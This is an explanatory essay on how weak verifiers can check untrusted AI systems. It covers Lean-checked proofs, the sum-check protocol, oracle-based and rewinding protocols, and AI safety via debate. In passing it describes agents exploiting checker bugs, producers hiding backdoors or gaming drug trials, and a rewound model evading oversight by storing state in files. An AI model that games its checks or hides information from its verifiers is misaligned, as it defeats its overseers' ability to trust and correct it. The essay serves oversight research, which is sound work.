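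One example is VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the two quantities still differ only in their plus and minus signs, but each has many more products to add up, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-by-20 grid. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids computing all these products. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

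Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for an *n*-by-*n* grid must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some positive constant *c*. Any polynomial *n*ᵏ equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. The bound is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method needs.

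This is a statement about every possible calculation and every size of grid, so no amount of testing could establish it. A proof, however, is finite. Its author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in Lean's language, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones or from accepted axioms. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof, however eloquent the explanation that comes with it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean proofs certify the results well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

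Checking a proof takes far less computation than searching for one. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the cost of finding its Navier–Stokes proof in the millions of dollars. Checking is an ordinary computing job, though it can be a large one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13.4 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem by hand, found that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, on a machine with 96 cores. The VP ≠ VNP proof has roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). If compile time were proportional to length, it would take about half a per cent as long to compile as the Fermat proof.

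Once a proof has been found, it must be written in a form that Lean accepts before Lean can check it. This was the whole task for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens of output. Much of the effort goes into details that people normally skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can carry out a few simple logical operations in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow had left this out of an earlier written proof because it is so obvious, yet it is very complicated to formalise. The verifier needs few resources to check a proof partly because the prover has done this extra work.

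### What people still have to check

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. In VP ≠ VNP, for example, a calculation may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition accidentally ruled out reuse, the theorem would be weaker because it would cover a narrower class of calculations, but Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. The definitions and the statement are a small part of the 73,000 lines, but reading them properly takes expertise.

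The statement of a known theorem needs less review. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program called a comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib. A new theorem may have no trusted statement to compare with. In Lean's public benchmark for AI systems, new problem statements therefore go through careful review, while software checks the solutions automatically.

The checker can also have bugs. Users had recently found some in Lean that could make it accept a false proof, and a determined agent might exploit one. Buzzard therefore looked for signs of cheating in the Fermat proof. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it flagged about 100 of the 13.4 million lines.

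Even a correct proof of the right statement may not help people understand why it is true. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean can settle whether a theorem is true without anyone understanding the proof, but overseers who need to know why a training method is safe would want an explanation too.

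### What makes checking hard

The table sorts the difficulties by their cause. Lean is very good at catching flaws that could be anywhere in a proof, and persuasive wording cannot make it accept an invalid one. It helps little when people cannot state what they want or have to wait for the consequences.

| What makes checking hard | Example | What the verifier lacks | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
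| No precise specification | Choosing a refrigerator; stating everything a payment program must do | Human judgment; knowing what to ask | Expert advice; agreed definitions and tests |
| Delayed consequences | A new diet; a drug with slow side effects | Elapsed time; information about the outcome | Long trials; limited use in the meantime |
| A flaw that could be anywhere | The bank's program; Kempe's proof | Computing steps or human attention | A formal proof; a critic that points to the flaw |
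| A producer that optimises to look right | Training code with a hidden backdoor | Knowledge of the producer's methods | Rejecting work that nobody can follow |

Many tasks have several of these problems at once. Leike describes a model that designs drugs by predicting their effects on the body but cannot explain its predictions. Overseers would have to run trials, and even those might miss side effects that take many years to appear. If the model optimised for passing trials, it could favour drugs whose harms appear only after the trials end.

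Automatic checks that use little compute are especially vulnerable to a producer that optimises to look right, because the producer can exploit whatever the checks leave out. In 2025, Ball, Goldwasser and co-authors proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters using much less compute than a model cannot catch every harmful request to it. A verifier may do better if it can also question the producer in ways the producer cannot predict, as in interactive proofs.

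## What can a weak verifier establish when it faces one untrusted AI?

An interactive proof allows a verifier with little computing power to check some claims for which nobody knows a short written proof, without trusting the prover. Instead of reading a finished proof, the verifier asks the prover questions that depend on random choices the prover cannot predict. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, dates the idea to the 1980s and calls it a major expansion of what counts as a proof.

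A cola tasting illustrates the basic idea. Ann says that two brands taste different, and Ben, who cannot tell them apart, doubts it. Nothing Ann writes down would prove it to him, so Ben tosses a coin where she cannot see it, pours one brand for heads and the other for tails, and asks her which one she is drinking. If she is bluffing, she has a one in two chance of being right each time and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

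Ben has to hide his coin, but many verifiers don't need secrets. Lecture notes from MIT describe interactive proofs in which the verifier sends the prover its random numbers. These proofs work because the prover has to commit to each answer before it sees the next number.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol is the basis of many interactive proofs. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. It checks a claim about the total of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. Take the polynomial

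g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

Three variables give eight inputs. When x₁ is 0, the four values of g are 0, 0, 0 and 1. When x₁ is 1, they are 2, 3, 2 and 4. The total is 12, and the prover's task is to convince the verifier of this. Each round replaces one variable with a random number:

1. The prover adds up g over x₂ and x₃ only, leaves x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier works out its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, and confirms that they add to 12.
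2. The verifier picks a random number for x₁, say 2. The prover's polynomial equals 69 there, so the prover must now show that the four values of g with x₁ = 2 add to 69. It adds up over x₃, leaves x₂ as the unknown, and sends 34 + X. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add to 69.
3. The verifier picks 3 for x₂, where 34 + X equals 37. The prover sends 16 + 5X, with x₃ as the unknown. The values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add to 37.
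4. The verifier picks 6 for x₃, where 16 + 5X equals 46. It then calculates g at (2, 3, 6) itself and gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 13. If it sent the true first polynomial, the verifier would catch the lie, because the values at 0 and 1 add to 12. The prover might instead send 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 13. This polynomial differs from the true one everywhere except at X = 0. If the verifier picks 2, the prover has to defend a total of 71 when the real one is 69. It must then lie again in the next round, and so on until the verifier calculates g for itself.

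The prover's cheating goes undetected only if the verifier picks a random number at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at most at three points, so the verifier makes this unlikely by drawing its numbers from a very large range. To stop the numbers from growing, both parties work modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The verifier also rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high, because it could agree with the true one at many points.

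*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the range. In the example, this bound is nine divided by the prime, or about four in a billion billion for a prime near 2⁶¹.

The protocol saves the verifier no work on a sum of eight terms, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. With 60 variables, the sum has more than 10¹⁸ terms, while the verifier needs 60 short rounds and one calculation of g.

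### From sums to computations

Sum-check can settle the claim that a graph has no valid colouring with three colours, which is the half of the colouring puzzle that had no quick check. The parties write a polynomial that equals 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for anything else, so its sum counts the valid colourings. They give each node three variables, one per colour. For two joined nodes u and v, the factor 1 − (u is red)(v is red) is 0 exactly when both are red. The polynomial is the product of such factors for every edge and colour, along with one factor per node that is 0 unless the node has exactly one colour.

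A graph with 100 nodes and 300 edges gives 300 variables and 1,000 factors. The verifier can calculate the polynomial at one point in a few thousand steps. If the prover convinces the verifier that the sum is zero, the verifier can conclude that no valid colouring exists. The prime must be larger than the largest possible count, so that a positive count cannot leave a remainder of zero. The honest prover has to add up 2³⁰⁰ terms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, if it uses the direct method.

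Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. Interactive proofs cannot handle problems outside this class, so theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE. The verifier runs in polynomial time, but the honest prover may need exponential time, which no AI system has.

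The original proof of the PCP theorem also uses sum-check, as *State of the Art Report* recounts. The theorem concerns written proofs. If a verifier could check a proof in polynomial time, the proof's author can rewrite it in a somewhat longer format that takes almost no reading to check. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check makes an error very unlikely.

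The format works because it spreads every error across the whole text, and because the text stays fixed while the verifier chooses where to look. An AI system that answers questions about a proof it has never written down could invent each answer to suit the question.

For oversight, the honest prover's workload matters as well as the verifier's. In a doubly efficient protocol, the honest prover runs in feasible time and the verifier needs far less. For example, counting the triangles in a network of 1,024 nodes directly means checking about 180 million groups of three nodes. With the sum-check protocol, the verifier's work is a small multiple of the work of reading the table of connections, which has about a million entries. The protocol takes 30 rounds, and the prover sends about 90 numbers. The prover's total work can stay within a constant multiple of the direct method's.

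Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a doubly efficient protocol for a much wider range of computations. They designed it for delegated computation, in which a customer pays someone with a bigger computer to run a program and wants to know that the result is right. Their protocol treats the program as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The circuit's size S is the number of operations, and its depth D is the number of layers. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes about a million operations but only 20 layers. The prover and verifier start from the output and use sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check alone.

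*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the running times for an input of length n. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time grows with n + D, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of S and on how small the error must be. The verifier therefore saves a lot of time on a computation that many machines could share, but little on a long chain of steps that each need the previous result, because D is then close to S.

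### Limits on the cheating prover

All the protocols described so far have statistical soundness, meaning that even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Protocols called arguments have a weaker guarantee, computational soundness, which protects the verifier only against provers that run in polynomial time. Thaler explains that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, as long as finding one takes an enormous amount of computing power.

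In return, arguments can be much shorter than interactive proofs. Suppose a prover claims to know a very long file with some property. ZKProof (2020), a group that works on standards for this kind of cryptography, reports strong evidence that no interactive proof can check every such claim with messages much shorter than the file. An argument can, because the prover first sends a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the file calculated so that nobody can feasibly find a second file to match it. The prover can then reveal single entries and show that they belong to the committed file.

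Computational soundness thus assumes that the prover's resources are limited, which is risky when the prover is an AI system that may become much better at mathematics. In October 2026, Akshima, Bacho and co-authors used the AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to design a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's encryption relies on that problem being hard. The new algorithm may be far too slow to break real keys, and it does not attack the functions that produce fingerprints. But Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on unproven assumptions of this kind while AI systems are testing them.

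### When human judgment is a black box

Suppose a computation combines a lawyer's answers to yes-or-no questions about a contract into a verdict. Sum-check needs a polynomial for every step. In the colouring puzzle, the parties could write "both nodes are red" as a multiplication because they knew the rule. Here they can write a polynomial for combining the answers, which is ordinary calculation, but not for the answers themselves, because nobody can write down the rule by which a lawyer judges a clause.

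The problem arises in the last step, when the verifier calculates the polynomial at a random point such as (2, 3, 6). Suppose each question to the lawyer is coded in 0s and 1s, with 1, 0, 1 standing for "Is clause 5 acceptable?". No question has the code 2, 3, 6, so the verifier cannot ask the lawyer about that point. The prover can supply a number, but the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

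In the language of complexity theory, the lawyer is an oracle, and a result relativises if it holds no matter which oracle all the parties can consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In 1994, Chang, Chor and co-authors proved that it fails for a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses. Researchers at UK AISI draw from this the rule of thumb that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule, which Chen and colleagues quote, applies when the verdict depends on people, experiments or other sources that nobody can express as a program. When a verifier checks a Lean proof or a delegated calculation, it can use the older results whether or not they relativise.

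Debate gets round the problem by adding a competing AI system and assuming that one of the two is truthful. With a single prover and no further assumptions, the problem has no solution for some computations that consult a random oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that any reliable verifier of these computations must query the oracle a number of times proportional to the computation's length. This is true even if the verifier can hold a long conversation with the prover, can run for as long as the original computation, and needs only computational soundness.

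Checking a few answers is not enough when the verdict depends on all of them. Suppose a procedure asks 10,000 questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. A prover can reverse the result by falsifying one answer, and a verifier that repeats only a few questions will almost certainly miss it. To cut the prover's chance of success to a third, the verifier would have to repeat about 6,700 questions. Barbara and colleagues prove that no cleverer method of questioning avoids this kind of workload in general. Human judgments are not random, however, so a protocol may still succeed if it can rely on some regularity in the computation or in the answers.

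### Why robustness makes spot checks enough

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed how to use one such regularity, robustness. A computation is robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of its oracle answers are wrong.

Suppose that a procedure asks 10,000 questions about a contract and approves it if more than half of the answers are favourable. For one contract, people would give only 4,400 favourable answers, so the procedure should reject it. To get the contract approved, a prover must present at least 5,001 favourable answers, of which at least 601 must be false. If the verifier picks 60 of the questions at random and puts them to people, it will find at least one false answer about 98 per cent of the time.

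Spot checks are enough only if the verifier can also establish that the prover fixed its list of answers before learning which ones the verifier would check, and that the verdict follows from the list. Once the answers are listed, the verdict can be calculated without consulting anyone, so checking it is an ordinary delegated computation that the older interactive proofs can handle.

Robustness depends on the case as well as the procedure. If people would give exactly 5,000 favourable answers, one false answer is enough to win approval, and spot checks are nearly useless. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust on every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input being checked. Either way, the verifier has to know or assume that the condition holds. The guarantee therefore does not cover close cases, where people may most want a reliable check.

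Follow-up questions make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a lawyer's answer about clause 1 decides which questions come next. A prover that falsifies this one answer can then report every later answer truthfully, even though the questions are the wrong ones. The formal definition counts this as a single false answer. A robust computation must reach the same verdict even then, so a procedure in which one early judgment determines everything that follows does not qualify.

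Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on every answer would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority. This may not be enough, because a prover can concentrate its lies on a few questions. Suppose five people answer each question in the odd-or-even procedure. The prover then has to falsify three of the 50,000 answers, and 60 random checks will miss them more than 99 per cent of the time. Redundancy handles scattered human errors well, but robustness also requires that no small group of questions can decide the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks can meet this requirement.

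Their protocols offer a choice between stronger soundness and less work for the verifier. In the version with statistical soundness, part of the verifier's computing time grows with the product of the circuit's depth and the number of answers that could be false without changing the output. If a computation involves a million questions and ε is 5 per cent, 50,000 answers could be false. The verifier avoids most of the human judgments but may save little computing time. Follow-up questions increase both. In the version with computational soundness, the prover commits to its list of answers with a fingerprint. The verifier's time then depends only on the length of the input and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε.

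Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs just one query and no robustness, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that lists its questions and another that lists the answers. The verifier picks a random point, reads off the question and answer there, and checks the answer with one query to the oracle. A single false answer makes the prover's polynomial differ from the true one almost everywhere, so one random check will very probably expose it. A database can be put into this form if its operator is willing to answer questions at the extra points, but nobody has shown that human judgment can be.

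### Rewinding the prover

The less demanding protocol for robust computations needs cryptography to stop the prover from changing its list of answers. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the July paper, found a way to do without cryptography when the prover is an AI model and the verifier controls the computer that runs it. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. The restored model has no memory of the first question.

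Rewinding the model to a saved state has the same effect as interviewing two suspects in separate rooms, where neither can adjust a story to fit the other's. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and the question, so the model's possible answers are fixed when the verifier saves the state, as if they were already listed in a table. Guan and colleagues prove that proofs with rewinding are as powerful as proofs with several provers who cannot communicate.

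Their protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including every answer from the oracle. It then encodes the record so that any two different records disagree in a large fraction of places.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state. Using sum-check and related tests, it reads a few places in the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each reading. These tests show whether the claimed output follows from the recorded answers.
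3. The verifier picks some oracle queries at random, recovers each recorded question and answer, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It accepts only if every answer matches.

The encoding is necessary because a false record might contain only one bad step, which a few random readings would miss. Encoding makes the false record differ from every valid one in many places.

The protocol has statistical soundness, and the verifier makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's running time depends on the input and output lengths and 1/ε, but not on the size of the computation. The honest prover's running time is proportional to that size. The verifier must first read the whole description of the circuit once and store a summary. It cannot skip this step for a general circuit, because changing one operation anywhere can change the output.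 The step adds little work per contract if the verifier will check the same procedure on thousands of contracts. For a single contract, the verifier would save human judgments but no computing time.

Rewinding can also reduce the prover's work. Guan and colleagues replaced the commitments in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, with rewinding. On a standard computation with no oracle, their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, because it had no fingerprints to calculate and the protocol could tolerate a larger chance of error per attempt. The protocol can tolerate more error because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees the result, whereas in the cryptographic version it can retry in private until it succeeds.

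The guarantee no longer holds if the model can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. For example, a model that can write to a file could record each question, read the record after being rewound, and adjust its next answer. The saved state is easy to define for a language model that only produces text. An agent with a web browser, shared folders and other agents to talk to has many more places to store information, and the verifier would have to restore or cut off all of them.

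### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues used the image classifier that receives only six pixels as the oracle in their test. It guesses the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation runs it on many different sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of its guesses agree with a proposed digit. They used 50 images and varied the number of guesses from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The table gives medians, with running times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

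| Oracle queries in the computation | Queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier needed about 76 queries at every size because the number depends only on ε and the acceptable chance of error. In these computations, about 31 per cent of the answers could be wrong without changing the output. The researchers wanted at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance that all the spot checks would miss a fraud. Since 0.69⁷⁶ and 0.69⁷⁷ are both about that small, 76 or 77 checks are enough. By the same formula, a computation that tolerated only 1 per cent of false answers would need about 2,800 checks.

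The savings in computing time were much smaller and began only at about seven million queries. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes. Guan and colleagues note that this comparison puts their protocol at a disadvantage, because the computer had precomputed the classifier's guesses and could look each one up in less than a billionth of a second. If each query instead took a person one minute to answer, 67 million queries would take about 128 years of non-stop work, while the verifier's 80 would take 80 minutes.

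That calculation leaves out the prover, which also needs all 67 million answers. In the theory it gets them from the oracle, but a real AI system would have to predict what people would say, and the protocol rejects if even one sampled answer is wrong. An honest prover that predicted people's answers correctly 99 per cent of the time would pass all 76 checks only about 47 per cent of the time. A verifier could allow a few mismatches when the computation is as robust as this one, but the published protocol does not. The protocol also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people sometimes change their answers.

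As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures the resources the protocol uses and gives little evidence of its usefulness. The output was a simple majority, so the verifier could have estimated it without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol is worth using only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The researchers also picked images for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the resources needed to save and restore the prover. The verifier restores the prover before every reading, which for a large model means copying its state each time. The verifier could skip a preliminary reading of the circuit only because the circuit repeats the same small blocks.

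### Signed answers

Another approach relies on signatures instead of robustness. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, suppose that the oracle digitally signs each answer. A laboratory might sign its test results, or a doctor each judgment about a patient. The prover can then use a cryptographic argument to show that it has a valid signature for every answer and that the output follows from those answers. The verifier need not repeat any questions, and it can check even the odd-or-even procedure.

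This method saves the verifier time, but somebody still has to answer and sign every question in the computation. A prover cannot forge signatures, so it cannot replace a person's judgment with a prediction. The method therefore suits databases and instruments better than a training process that must use few human judgments. Its original purpose was to protect privacy. Chiesa and colleagues also proved that, without signatures, some computations that consult an oracle cannot be verified unless the private data behind them is revealed, even by a slow verifier or through debate.

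The table compares the single-prover protocols. "Any prover" means that the guarantee holds however much computing power the prover has.

| Protocol | Sound against | What it requires | Verifier's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | Any prover | A computation with no oracle | None |
| Chen and colleagues, statistical version | Any prover | Robustness | Proportional to 1/ε, and more with follow-up questions |
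| Chen and colleagues, computational version | Polynomial-time provers | Robustness; secure fingerprints | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Polynomial-time provers | An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | One |
| Guan and colleagues | Any prover that the verifier can fully rewind | Robustness on the input in question | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Chiesa and colleagues | Polynomial-time provers | A trusted signer who answers every question | Signatures take their place |

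Every protocol in the table checks that an output matches what a particular procedure would produce, so somebody must be able to write that procedure down. For a contract, that means listing the questions to ask people and the rule for combining their answers. A proof cannot correct for a question that nobody thought to include, as with the bank's program. Chen and colleagues name as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do.

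## How does a second, competing AI help a limited judge?

In the odd-or-even procedure, a verifier with a single prover has to repeat thousands of the 10,000 questions to have a good chance of finding one false answer. But if a second AI system knows the correct answers, it can point to the false one, and the verifier has to repeat only that question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game that relies on this kind of help.

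### The game

Two debaters, conventionally called Alice and Bob, try to win over a judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other.

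In one of the proposal's examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might have felt sure of Bali after hearing the two answers, and then of Alaska after hearing about the passport. Because a judge can feel sure too early, the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

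The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, such as which place has better beaches. Each debater picks the point most likely to win, so the debate follows a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. A debater who switches answers loses, so if Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, Bob should have won.

The last point the two AIs dispute can be much narrower than the original question. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an argument about a complex change to a program comes down to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

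Developers would hold these debates during training. Afterwards, the system can simply state its answer.

### Why taking turns is so powerful

Suppose the holiday question is whether some destination has a good reply to every objection. Let H(x, y, z) be true if the judge finds that reply z answers objection y to destination x. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", the claim is

∃x ∀y ∃z H(x, y, z).

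Alice defends the claim, so she chooses the destination x and the reply z, while Bob chooses the objection y. If the claim is true, Alice can name a suitable destination and answer any objection Bob raises. If it is false, Bob can raise an objection that has no good reply, whichever destination Alice names. The debater who is right therefore wins if both play perfectly. With 100 options at each turn, there are a million combinations, but the judge considers only the one the debaters chose.

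Each additional turn multiplies the number of combinations by 100 but adds only one statement for the judge to read. The table shows how the range of questions grows with the number of turns, where q is the question and H is any check that takes polynomial time.

| Turns | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
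| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems with solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) | PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory |

The last row follows from a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind. The debaters make the choices in the formula, and the judge does the final check. Theorists write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

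Interactive proofs with one prover also reach PSPACE, so for ordinary computations a second AI does not extend the range of problems a judge can check. It helps when H is a black box, such as a person's judgment, because the sum-check protocol used in one-prover proofs can end with a question that no person could answer. In a debate, x, y and z are always a real destination, objection and reply, so the judge can answer the final question directly. The argument uses no facts about how H works inside, so DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, as Chen and colleagues note.

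Counting primes shows how a long debate proceeds. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice claims 78,500, she must also state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check about 20 sums and test whether one number is prime.

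Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies, because the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. The best method they cite for counting the primes with up to 100 binary digits would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion, so a real debater might not know the right count.

### A judge who sees six pixels

The 2018 proposal includes one experiment, in which an image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. One version of the classifier saw six pixels of an image, and the other saw four. Irving and colleagues trained both on randomly chosen pixels of the digits' ink. Guan and colleagues later used the six-pixel version as their oracle.

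Both debaters saw the whole image. One always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The judge saw only the revealed pixels.

The researchers tried two sets of rules. Under the looser rules, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the dishonest debater won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Under the stricter rules, the dishonest debater had to name a wrong digit at the start, and the judge decided which of the two debaters' digits was more likely. They played a separate game for each of the nine possible wrong digits, and the honest debater had to win all nine.

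| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the lying debater commit to one wrong digit accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. A debater committed to calling a 4 a 9 has to defend that claim against every pixel its opponent reveals, and cannot switch to another wrong digit that fits the pixels better.

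The judge had limited information and also did far less computing than the debaters. The debaters chose each move by simulating 10,000 ways the game might continue and having the judge score each outcome. They therefore called the judge about 60,000 times in a six-move game, while the final verdict took only one call.

The honest debater usually won in this experiment. This does not show that training would make a debater honest, because the researchers assigned the roles. All the evidence was true, whereas a debater arguing about a contract could misquote it. The debaters could also test their moves on the judge in advance, which would be much harder with a human judge.

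The rules also made some lies unusually easy. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not disprove a claim that the digit was an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal games, but they reported no formal results.

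### Checking one step of a written-out computation

Cross-examination takes the idea of commitment further. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. If a circuit of s gates can do the computation, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with a million gates, the method works as follows:

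1. Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate, which takes a million bits.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. A number up to a million takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. If the gate's value is wrong for those inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

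The judge reads 23 bits in total. For a billion gates, the number is 33.

If the true output is 1 and Alice has written 0, there must be a faulty gate for Bob to find. The earliest false value in Alice's record has correct inputs, so it cannot follow from them. If Alice instead writes 1 for the output, Bob can point to the output gate, where her record contradicts the claim that the output is 0.

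No method can do much better in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the output depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read, and accepting some errors, would lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

Cross-examination also works on debate itself. At the end of a long debate, Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have done, and Bob looks for a faulty step. For any problem that debate can solve with a polynomial-time judge, the judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

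A similar method works for the odd-or-even procedure. Alice lists all 10,000 answers with a running tally, and Bob points to either a mistake in the tally or a false answer. The judge then checks one step of the tally or puts one question to a person. This assumes that people answer consistently and that Bob can predict their answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions would affect their count in general.

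The figure of 23 bits is easy to misread as 23 acts of judgment. Twenty of the bits are just the address of the disputed gate, and the judge checks one gate however large the circuit is. The count also leaves out several costs:

- **Length of the record.** Alice writes a million values so that the judge can read three of them. The definition sets no limit on how much the debaters write.
- **The debaters' effort.** Bob has to find the faulty gate, which could mean redoing the whole computation. The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power.
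- **The difficulty of each judgment.** A computer checks a gate almost instantly. An expert may need an hour to judge a contract clause, and may get it wrong.
- **Knowledge of the procedure.** The judge has to know which operation belongs at the address that Bob gives.

When a computation is too long to write out, Bob can use another form of cross-examination, in which he questions separate copies of Alice that cannot see each other's answers, much as Guan and colleagues question a model that they rewind. The copies can answer consistently only if Alice has settled on the details beforehand. According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination allows debaters with unlimited computing power to settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

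### What debate needs in return

A judge can do this little work only if the debaters meet conditions that interactive proofs with one prover do not impose:

- the debaters have about the same ability
- at least one of them argues for the truth
- both play close to the best possible game
- lies are harder to defend than to refute

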